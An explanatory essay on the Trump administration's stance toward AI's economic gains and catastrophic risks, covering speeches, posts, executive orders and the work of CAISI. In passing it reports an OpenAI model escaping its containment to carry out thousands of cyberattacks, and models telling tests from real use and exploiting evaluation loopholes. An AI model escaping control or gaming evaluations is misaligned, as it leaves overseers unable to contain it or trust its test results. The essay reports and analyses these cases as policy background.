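# Should the US government embrace AI's economic promise while playing down its catastrophic risks?

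## The question and what it turns on

President Donald Trump's second administration treats artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of growth, investment and advantage over China. Many researchers, and some executives at the companies building AI, think it could also kill very large numbers of people or disable essential systems. Whether the US government should embrace the economic promise while playing down these dangers depends partly on how large the gains and risks are. It also depends on whether large gains are a reason to play down the risks.

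Trump gave his own answer on 7 January 2026, in an Oval Office interview with four reporters (The New York Times, 2026). He had compared AI with cryptocurrency, as something that either China or the United States was going to get. When the reporter Tyler Pager said that many Americans feared for their jobs, Trump said he thought "just the opposite". He said AI would be "a tremendous job producer" and that his problem was a shortage of people to fill the jobs, "and that's where robots come in". Pager asked whether he had concerns about the ways in which AI could be weaponised. "No, I don't," Trump said, adding that whoever won the "artificial intelligence war" would lead the world. David Sanger then asked whether it concerned him that AI was fuelling the kind of cyberintrusion that China had mastered, and Trump said no. When Sanger brought up Salt Typhoon, a hacking operation that had reached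 Trump's own phone systems, Trump replied that China "did that anyway" and that the United States does the same to China.

The New York Times reported the exchange under the headline *Trump Sees AI's Economic Promise, While Dismissing Potential Threats*, which summarizes his answers fairly. It is unclear whether Trump meant that nobody is likely to turn AI into a weapon, or that somebody will and it had better be the United States. The word "war" suggests the second reading, but the replies are too short to settle it.

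Trump's attitude has also shifted since then. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped the laboratory environment meant to contain it and conducted more than 17,000 cyberattacks, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). Trump told the site, "We're looking at controls", and said "we have to be careful in both ways". By September he was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

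### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of essential systems, because people misuse it or lose control of it. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which the harm would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. People often confuse the two in public debate, so someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction seems to have answered a worry about an AI-assisted epidemic.

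Legislators have had to define catastrophic risk more exactly. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, counts a risk as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which the law identifies by the amount of computing used to train it. And the model must do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law's threshold for harm is far lower than the disasters most of the warnings describe. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover much of what Pager may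 have meant by "weaponized".

Misuse is the easier route to understand. Someone already wants to do harm but lacks the skill, and an AI system supplies some of it. With biological weapons, the missing skill may be laboratory technique. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back. In a cyberattack, the system finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction)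 found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same ability helps people repair software, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This can happen without a malicious user, but three conditions would have to be met at once. The system would need the ability to undermine control, for instance by hiding what it does and carrying out long plans. It would need a tendency to use that ability against people's intentions. And people would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for example with access to power grids or to cloud computers on which it could copy itself.

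The tendency is the least intuitive of these, and a small experiment described by Bengio and colleagues shows how one can arise by accident. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not afterwards. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities that a real loss of control would require. Their evidence stops in December 2025, half a year before the OpenAI escape.

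Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would make progress accelerate. People would then have less time to find the faults in one generation of systems before the next arrived, so it matters even though it is not a harm in itself. Bengio and colleagues treat such an acceleration as one plausible course up to 2030, alongside a plateau and steady progress at current rates.

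### What counts as a gain

The economic upside consists of the actual or expected gains from AI in output, income, jobs and health. One of these can rise without the others. A robot that fills a vacancy adds to output, and probably to its owner's income, but it doesn't employ anybody, so Trump's answer about jobs contained two predictions, one about output and one about employment. Whether people end up with more work depends on what follows the productivity gain. A firm that can make the same amount with fewer workers may cut jobs, or it may find enough new demand to keep them, and the extra income may create work in other trades. Bengio and colleagues found economists divided on whether the new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

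Investment is another quantity, and politicians often use it to stand for all the others. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reports an administration official's account that Trump's interest in AI grew when he saw that AI companies could spend orders of magnitude more than the $5 billion or $10 billion a big car company might promise. Building a data centre raises measured output during construction, but whether it makes the country richer in the long run depends on what people do with it later. Sanger raised this in the January interview when he asked about an AI "bubble", and Trump answered by talking about companies leaving Japan and Germany to build in America.

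### Four things that "downplaying" can mean

Strictly speaking, playing down a risk means presenting it as smaller than the available evidence supports. Critics of the administration use the phrase more loosely, for at least four kinds of conduct, and an honest official who thought the risk was low might do any of them.

The plainest way to play down a risk is to tell the public that it is small. An official who says this may be right, and his judgement is honest if he can point to the evidence for it and would revise it if the evidence changed. California drew a similar line for AI developers in SB 53, which forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer therefore needs reasonable grounds as well as sincerity. The law does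 not cover presidents, but its test is usable for them too.

A government may also decline to measure the risk. Someone who sincerely thinks a danger is small usually has reason to keep checking, because the estimate depends on the checks. There is a good reason to doubt the tests, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring result may be misleading. An official who gave up on testing for that reason would have to say that the size of the risk is unknown, not that it is low.

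It is much harder to tell what an official thinks of the risk from his failure to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An official could think the danger is considerable and still not act because no proposed rule would reduce it.

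Last, a government can stop others from acting. In the US this largely means preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. Semafor's writer described the administration as "working overtime" to block both state and federal restraints on the largest AI companies. A low estimate of the risk cannot by itself justify blocking state laws. A state law against something that will never happen is wasteful, but the federal government needs a further reason to forbid it, for example that fifty sets of rules would burden companies far beyond the states that wrote them. That reason could be sound even if the risk were high, provided a federal rule replaced the state ones.

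### The argument for the official attitude

The statements of Trump and his allies add up to an argument with four premises.

1. *The gains are large.* Many in the administration, according to Semafor's writer, believe that the bet on AI is powering virtually all of the country's economic growth. National accounts can test this, if economists separate spending on data centres from the output that AI makes possible. So can studies that compare workers and firms that use AI heavily with those that don't. For gains still to come there are only forecasts, which are as good as their assumptions.

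2. *The risks are remote or speculative.* Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave reporters a version of this when he explained the president's "hoax" remarks. In his account, which Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quoted, the media and social media get "spun up" over a catastrophe and everybody predicts death within ten years. Some experts hold a more careful form of the view. They argue that AI systems will never acquire the abilities that a loss of control requires, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Tests of what models can do, and reports of what they have done, bear on this premise directly. Surveys of experts bear on it less directly, since they collect opinions about the same evidence. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak support, because a rare event leaves no trace until it happens.

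3. *Caution would forfeit the gains, or the lead over China.* In July, as Mitchell reported, Trump said that he did not want restrictions that would make the United States "come in second to China". He has also asked why AI companies want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’: Trump rejects AI danger warnings* reported. The strongest form of the premise counts lives as well as money, since a medicine that arrives two years late has a death toll too. The evidence that can test it includes the cost of complying with particular rules, the record of regulated industries, measured gaps between American and Chinese models, and China's own conduct.

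4. *Public alarm is itself harmful.* Gulf News linked growing international alarm about AI to a fall in share prices in September, and reported that opposition to data centres had become a major issue in the midterm elections. Frightened investors, voters and customers could slow a useful technology without any regulator's help. Researchers can look at share prices around the dates of warnings, at decisions on permits for data centres, and at whether worried people use AI less. A fall in share prices is ambiguous, however: if the warning was correct, investors were right to sell.

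Only the premise about alarm gives a reason to *talk* as though the risk were small. Someone who accepted only the claims about AI's economic gains, the remoteness of catastrophe and the drawbacks of caution could oppose every proposed rule and still describe the dangers accurately, including the uncertainties.

### The critics' argument

Critics can accept that the gains are large. Their case needs three other premises.

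5. *The risks are material.* This does not require a catastrophe to be likely. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think loss of control likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be, and that others find it implausible. The evidence is the same as for the claim of remoteness, and it is uneven. For cyberattacks it includes real cases. For loss of control it consists largely of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Who gives the warning matters as well, because AI executives have commercial interests of their own. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, whom Truthout quoted, said that one "can't really trust" these "self-interested billionaires", yet she took them seriously on the danger and wanted strict regulation in place of self-regulation.

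6. *The gains do not depend on denying the risks.* Bengio and colleagues go further and argue that AI will reach its full potential only if people manage the risks, since misuse and malfunctions erode trust and impede adoption. California's legislators wrote both halves into SB 53. They found that AI could advance medicine and wildfire forecasting, and in the same act they required developers with revenues above $500 million to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. One can test the premise by following investment and adoption under such rules, and by studying how other hazardous technologies grew once governments had acknowledged the hazard.

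7. *An accident would destroy the gains as well.* It could do so physically, or through the public's reaction, if a disaster led governments to ban far more than careful rules would have restricted. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the evidence has to come from accidents in other industries and from economic models.

A small piece of arithmetic shows where the two arguments meet. Suppose that some precaution would lower the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, that the catastrophe would cost L, and that the precaution would forfeit gains worth C. On average the precaution pays for itself if

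Δp × L > C.

As an invented example, a precaution that removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion loss would be worth up to $10 billion. The total gain from AI affects the inequality only through C and L. It raises C if caution would forfeit a large share of the gain, as the official position assumes. It raises L if a catastrophe would wipe out the gain, and in that case, the more AI is worth, the more a government should be willing to pay to avoid the catastrophe.

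## What the president and his officials have said

Public statements are good evidence of what officials want people to think and of which points they stress. They are weaker evidence of private belief, since a worried president might still speak confidently to calm investors. They are also an uncertain guide to policy, because governments often act contrary to what they say.

### Paris, New York and Davos

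Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, but about "AI opportunity". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of risk-averse European regulation. Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a statement at the summit but the United States did not.

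Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces Vance's four main points. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would keep it on a "pro-worker growth path". He also said AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who spoke of replacing workers "really miss the point". Many newspapers, including The Washington Times (2025), quoted his statement that the "AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety"; he said power plants and chip factories would win it.

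Near the end, Vance qualified his argument, saying it "doesn't mean" that "all concerns about safety go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) treats this as a concession before the main point. The fullest text of the speech is *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), but a language model tidied the grammar, so its exact wording is unreliable. In that text, Vance also acknowledged that authoritarian governments had used AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to block them. He compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse by an enemy but not loss of control, where the danger doesn't depend on who has the AI.

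In a speech to the United Nations on 23 September 2025, Trump called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the pandemic, according to a transcript published by CNN (2025). He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not mention that AI might also help people make these weapons. He added that a lot of people were saying AI could be "one of the great things ever" but that it "also can be dangerous", without saying what the danger was. He had been more specific in 2024, when, according to Semafor, he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) could start a nuclear war and that "we have to be very careful with it".

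Trump spoke at length about climate change in the same UN speech. He recalled a UN official's 1982 prediction of a global catastrophe by 2000, and called climate change "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". A year after the speech, he used this argument against warnings about AI. But he does not dismiss every warning of catastrophe. In the UN speech he said of the most powerful weapons that if anyone used them, "the world literally might come to an end".

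David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", argued against pessimism about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, two weeks after Trump's interview with The New York Times. Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* that Sacks regarded the "doomer" mindset as a "self-inflicted injury". Sacks feared a "fit of pessimism" in which the states would pass 1,200 different AI laws and the country could lose the race. He cited Stanford University research in which 83% of respondents in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. These figures measure opinion and don't show that pessimism has slowed any American laboratory. The American public was more pessimistic than China's, yet by Trump's own account the United States was leading.

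### June and July 2026

In June Trump told Axios that AI was "bigger than the internet" and predicted advances in medicine and science, according to MEAWW's *Trump calls AI 'bigger than the internet', raises concerns about Anthropic*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had troubled his administration about a week earlier. "We didn't like what they were doing," he said, without explaining what that was. In answer to a question, he said he would consider using powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private companies to serve national defence.

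This is a two-word reply to a hypothetical question, but it suggests that he has no objection in principle to federal power over AI companies. He didn't say what he would use the power for. A president could use such a law to make a company slow down, or to make it supply the military with a model it would rather withhold. In July, after the OpenAI model escaped, he said that his administration was looking at controls.

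### September 2026

The September remarks followed a public quarrel inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

On 10 September, as Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He said he was concerned about the "very bad position" the country would be in if it didn't win AI, and he put its lead over China at about a year. The question was only about extinction, so his answer doesn't rule out worry about an epidemic or a cyberattack. But he had given much the same answer in January when the subject was weapons.

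On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for pacing AI development, reporters at Trump's golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). But he said "very negative forces" were raising the matter and "bringing up things that won't happen". This was a forecast, whereas in Dallas he had only described his own lack of concern. By the next morning, Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, had reported him insisting that AI would bring "more good than bad", a weaker claim that allows for some bad.

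On 14 September, Trump published a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) described them as a sharp escalation. Trump named himself the "Hoax Buster", called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Fifteen days later he signed the Accord, under which six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, so even his firmest statement was a poor guide to what he would sign.

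On the same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told the audience "The robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax". According to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, he then said "we have to be a little bit careful" and "we have to do it prudently", but added that this did not mean stopping an industry. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a hoax would not call for caution. He may have meant that a takeover by machines is a fiction but lesser harms are real, though he didn't say which harms.

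Huang's own position was less sweeping. Scribner reported that Huang credited Coxon with "great courage" and thought companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Huang rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science". Nvidia sells the chips that advanced models run on, so he has a large financial interest in this debate.

On 21 September, Trump gave his longest written argument in a post that Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that the people who had predicted death from global warming "are the people that are now saying that AI is going to kill us". He said he would not "stifle Growth" of something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also said "We will be careful", and that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in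 if we have to". In another post that month, which 24 Chasa's *Тръмп ще ускорява развитието на изкуствения интелект въпреки опасностите* paraphrased, he promised a new force, modelled on the Space Force he had founded in his first term, to deal with AI's bad effects under the criminal code.

These are his most concrete statements about precaution, and they rely on criminal law. Criminal law suits misuse, because there is an offender to catch and the threat of prison may deter him. It suits loss of control much less well, because an AI system cannot go to prison, its developer may have broken no law, and prosecution usually comes after the damage is done.

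On 22 September, Trump returned to the United Nations and announced that US documents would call AI "super intelligence". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that he vowed to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (Clark, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, stressed his refusal to let "globalists" control it. This does not strictly contradict his proposal of the year before, because a government can want an international system that uses AI to police biological weapons and still reject international control of AI.

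### October and November 2026

Much of what Trump said in the autumn concerned the new name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order to adopt it on 29 September. In early October, according to Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale*, he wrote that the White House considered anyone who preferred the old term an enemy. On 27 October he promised to ban the old term from "all relevant documents". The official reason for the change mentioned only the technology's benefits. According to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the government should use a name that "reflects the full promise and opportunities of this technology".

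Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November after campaigning for AI regulation and against the costs of data centres. Share prices fell sharply, and Trump blamed the Democrats, according to OhmyNews' *트럼프 "초지능은 황금"… '데이터센터 규제' 민주당에 반격*. On 6 November he posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that "want to become RICH by having them". He added "They are GOLD" and said only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. The plural suggests he was thinking of data centres. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, which many of them fear. Trump uses the word for all AI, so the post is not evidence that he wants what the researchers describe.

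The president's latest statement came on 28 November, when he complained that the Fox News anchor Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He wrote that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would "soon be making that term mandatory", meaning "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* noted that the president did not explain who would have to use it.

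### Three kinds of reason

**Jobs and wealth.** Vance promised in Paris that AI would make workers more productive and raise their wages. Trump has made a narrower claim, summarised by OhmyNews, that data centres help the communities that accept them to create jobs and cut taxes. His post of 6 November promised the states riches without mentioning jobs or taxes. A state could gain tax revenue from a data centre while its office workers lost their jobs to the software running there. These claims are about how large AI's economic benefits will be, so they cannot show that the danger is small.

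The reason Trump repeats most often is the race with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he says, and he seems to fall back on this when asked about safety. In Dallas he answered a question about extinction by talking about the race. Even if the warnings are true, a president might reasonably decide that a Chinese lead in a decisive technology would be worse than the danger, and say so. Trump has come close to this at times. In 2024, for example, he called deepfakes dangerous and concluded that the country had to take the lead because AI was "going to happen" anyway. By September 2026 he was also denying the danger.

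The president and his officials have grown more suspicious of the motives of people who warn about AI. Vance said in Paris that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. It is a familiar and reasonable worry that large firms will use rules to keep out smaller ones. Sacks went further and spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. According to Basu, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Within days, Trump spoke of a "sick conspiracy".

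Vance's version and Trump's don't fit together well. Vance suspected that big companies want regulation because it would help them. Trump asked why their executives would want regulation that would bankrupt them, and took this as a sign that something was wrong. If the rules would ruin the companies, sincerity is a better explanation than profit for why their executives ask for them. Both claims could be true if executives expect the rules to hurt their rivals more than themselves, or if they have miscalculated.

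Trump's comparison with climate change has a similar weakness. Past failures are a reason to trust a forecaster less, but Trump offered no evidence that the people warning about AI were the people who had warned about climate change. The best-known of those warning about AI that month were an AI researcher and the head of an AI company. The post also relied on the claim that the planet had been cooling, which NASA rejects, as Raw Story pointed out. Even a sound version of the argument would leave open what AI systems can do, because it concerns only the people giving the warnings. Trump's forecast could still turn out to be right, but his post offers little to satisfy the test from California's law, that a statement about risk should be sincere and have reasonable grounds.

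### Explanations of the attitude

Trump said little about AI during the 2024 campaign, and several journalists have tried to explain why it became so important to him. Ben Smith, Semafor's editor, emphasised the scale of investment, which an unnamed official said had impressed Trump. Consistent with this, Trump stood beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day after his inauguration in January 2025 to announce a $500 billion investment. But the account comes from a single official, who may have preferred a story in which the president responds to numbers. Smith also thought that Trump had arrived without a political message about AI, and that the White House had since tried to supply one by describing AI as the space race of a new cold war.

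Basu offered a broader explanation, that the story Silicon Valley tells about AI is "almost perfectly calibrated to Trump's instincts", with a race that America is winning, huge buildings, a rising stock market, and rich men competing for his attention. The warnings then came from experts who tell him no, whom he has long opposed. Basu concluded that Trump now regards the boom as his own and the safety movement as an attempt to deny him his place in history. In this account, allies in the industry had already begun to describe the panic as manufactured, and Trump added his own grievances to their claim.

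These are interpretations, and no public record can confirm a motive, but the 2025 UN speech gives Basu some support. Trump cited failed predictions and used the word "hoax" against climate science a year before he did the same with AI, which suggests that he fitted the new warnings into an existing pattern. A simpler possibility is that he thinks the warnings are wrong, for the same reasons he distrusts other experts. On either account, his attitude comes more from his view of the people giving the warnings than from tests of AI models.

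### Dissent among Republicans, and the Democrats

Not all Republicans have followed Trump. According to Semafor, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson spent 2025 promoting the opposite story, that a few Californian oligarchs are selling something that will put Americans out of work, hold back their children's mental growth and replace their faith. This populist objection is mainly to the companies' power and AI's effects on ordinary life, and only a small part of it concerns catastrophes that cause mass deaths. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called in December 2025 for more limits on building data centres. That month, Republican lawmakers, who were divided on the subject, removed a provision to block state AI laws from the annual defence bill. Smith had also met a Republican operative who was looking for a candidate to campaign against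 AI in the 2028 primaries and outflank Vance.

Other conservatives joined the dispute over the name. Brit Hume, the chief political analyst at Fox News, replied to Trump that Americans were free to call the technology what they liked, as RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026) reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, once among his most loyal supporters in Congress, told his staff to remind him of the First Amendment. Both were defending free speech, so someone could share their objection and still agree with Trump that the risks are small.

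Not all Democrats oppose the investment. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, argued alongside Oklahoma's Republican governor, Kevin Stitt, that data centres were an opportunity for their states. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, wanted a moratorium on building them. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat elected governor of Texas in November, told CNN that she didn't hate data centres but that work on them should stop until the state had protections for residents.

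In September, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, addressed catastrophic risk by supporting the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill. "Humans must be able to turn off all AI models and agents," he said. After the midterms, Democrats were preparing bills that could require independent safety assessments of advanced systems and settle when companies are liable for harm, Hindustan Times reported, though Trump can veto them. According to OhmyNews, the Democrats don't want to hand the lead to China either, so they disagree with Trump less about whether the race matters than about what the country can safely do during it.

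## What the government has done

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act to make companies notify the government when they trained very large models, using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, and share the results of their safety tests. Because an executive order had created that duty, Trump could end it without Congress. Three days later he signed a replacement, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to draw up a plan.

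### The safety institute under another name

Biden's administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and Trump's kept it. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". MeriTalk reported that Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since its standards were only advice and companies gave it their models voluntarily.

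The new centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). All three are forms of misuse, and loss of control isn't listed, although "such as" leaves room for it. MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He seems to have been largely right, since CAISI went on testing unreleased models.

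### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Much of it is about removing obstacles to AI. It recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review investigations it opened under Biden, and that the government speed up permits for data centres. It also recommends that agencies consider how strictly a state regulates AI when deciding whether to award AI funding there.

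The same plan treats several catastrophic risks as real. It says that the most powerful systems might soon pose new dangers to national security, including in cyberattacks and in the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It calls for CAISI to test frontier models for these dangers together with the developers. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, told an audience in Davos six months later that pessimism was a self-inflicted injury.

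On biology, the plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. This could keep someone from getting the material for a pathogen even if an AI model had already explained how to make it. Suppliers would also share information so that a customer refused by one company couldn't go to another. But the requirement wouldn't cover private laboratories that take no federal research funding.

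The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in a passage on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output) and control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set). It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain a model's outputs, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan justifies the programme on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake, but a researcher worried about human extinction would want much the same work done.

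The plan gave agencies these recommendations but no money or new powers, so it is better evidence of what officials believed than of what they did. The officials who wrote it plainly did not think the dangers were a hoax.

### The order against state laws

Congress twice declined to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Republican lawmakers dropped a similar provision from the defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. According to techyes' *Trump signs AI executive order pushing to ban state laws*, it directs federal agencies to challenge many of the state laws that restrict AI.

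A president cannot annul a state law himself, because only Congress or a court can do that. The order therefore works indirectly:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states, on the grounds that their AI laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal law.
- The commerce secretary draws up a list of state laws that he considers onerous.
- States on the list can lose part of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme, and agencies may attach similar conditions to other grants.
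- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard that would override state ones, and the FTC explains when its own rules against deception do so.
- White House advisers draft a bill that would give the country a single framework.

The threat to funding can have an effect before any judge rules, since a legislature may protect its grants by dropping a bill. It affects poor and rural states most and California much less.

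Trump told his advisers that the draft bill should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI, but he did not name catastrophic risk. That left California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks, open to challenge while no federal law required the same.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations, which could use the model to repair their own systems. Over the next two months the administration signed new testing agreements, issued an order on frontier models and, for a time, kept Anthropic's best models off the market.

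CAISI signed the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had already renegotiated its predecessor's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, outlines how the testing works. CAISI examines models before and after release. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as how reliably it refuses. Experts from other agencies may join in, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By the time it signed the May agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

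That programme is substantial, even though the president says he has no concerns. But CAISI cannot stop a release, and outsiders cannot check most of what it finds.

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after postponing it in May. It was milder than the drafts, which had asked companies to give the government 90 days of early access to their most advanced models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text reduced this to 30 days, which Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) interpreted as a concession to business.

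The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether their model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. This resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos, although the order doesn't mention that model.

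Developers' participation is voluntary at every step. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The definition of a covered model is also narrow, so a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The order is firmer about the government's own computers. It gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, 30 days to issue binding directives that strengthen federal systems. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse in which agencies and companies look for vulnerabilities, verify them and distribute fixes. These measures could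 reduce the harm from a cyberattack, whether a person or a runaway AI agent launched it.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing, the administration imposed something very like it on Anthropic. It issued a directive under export-control law requiring the company to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented.

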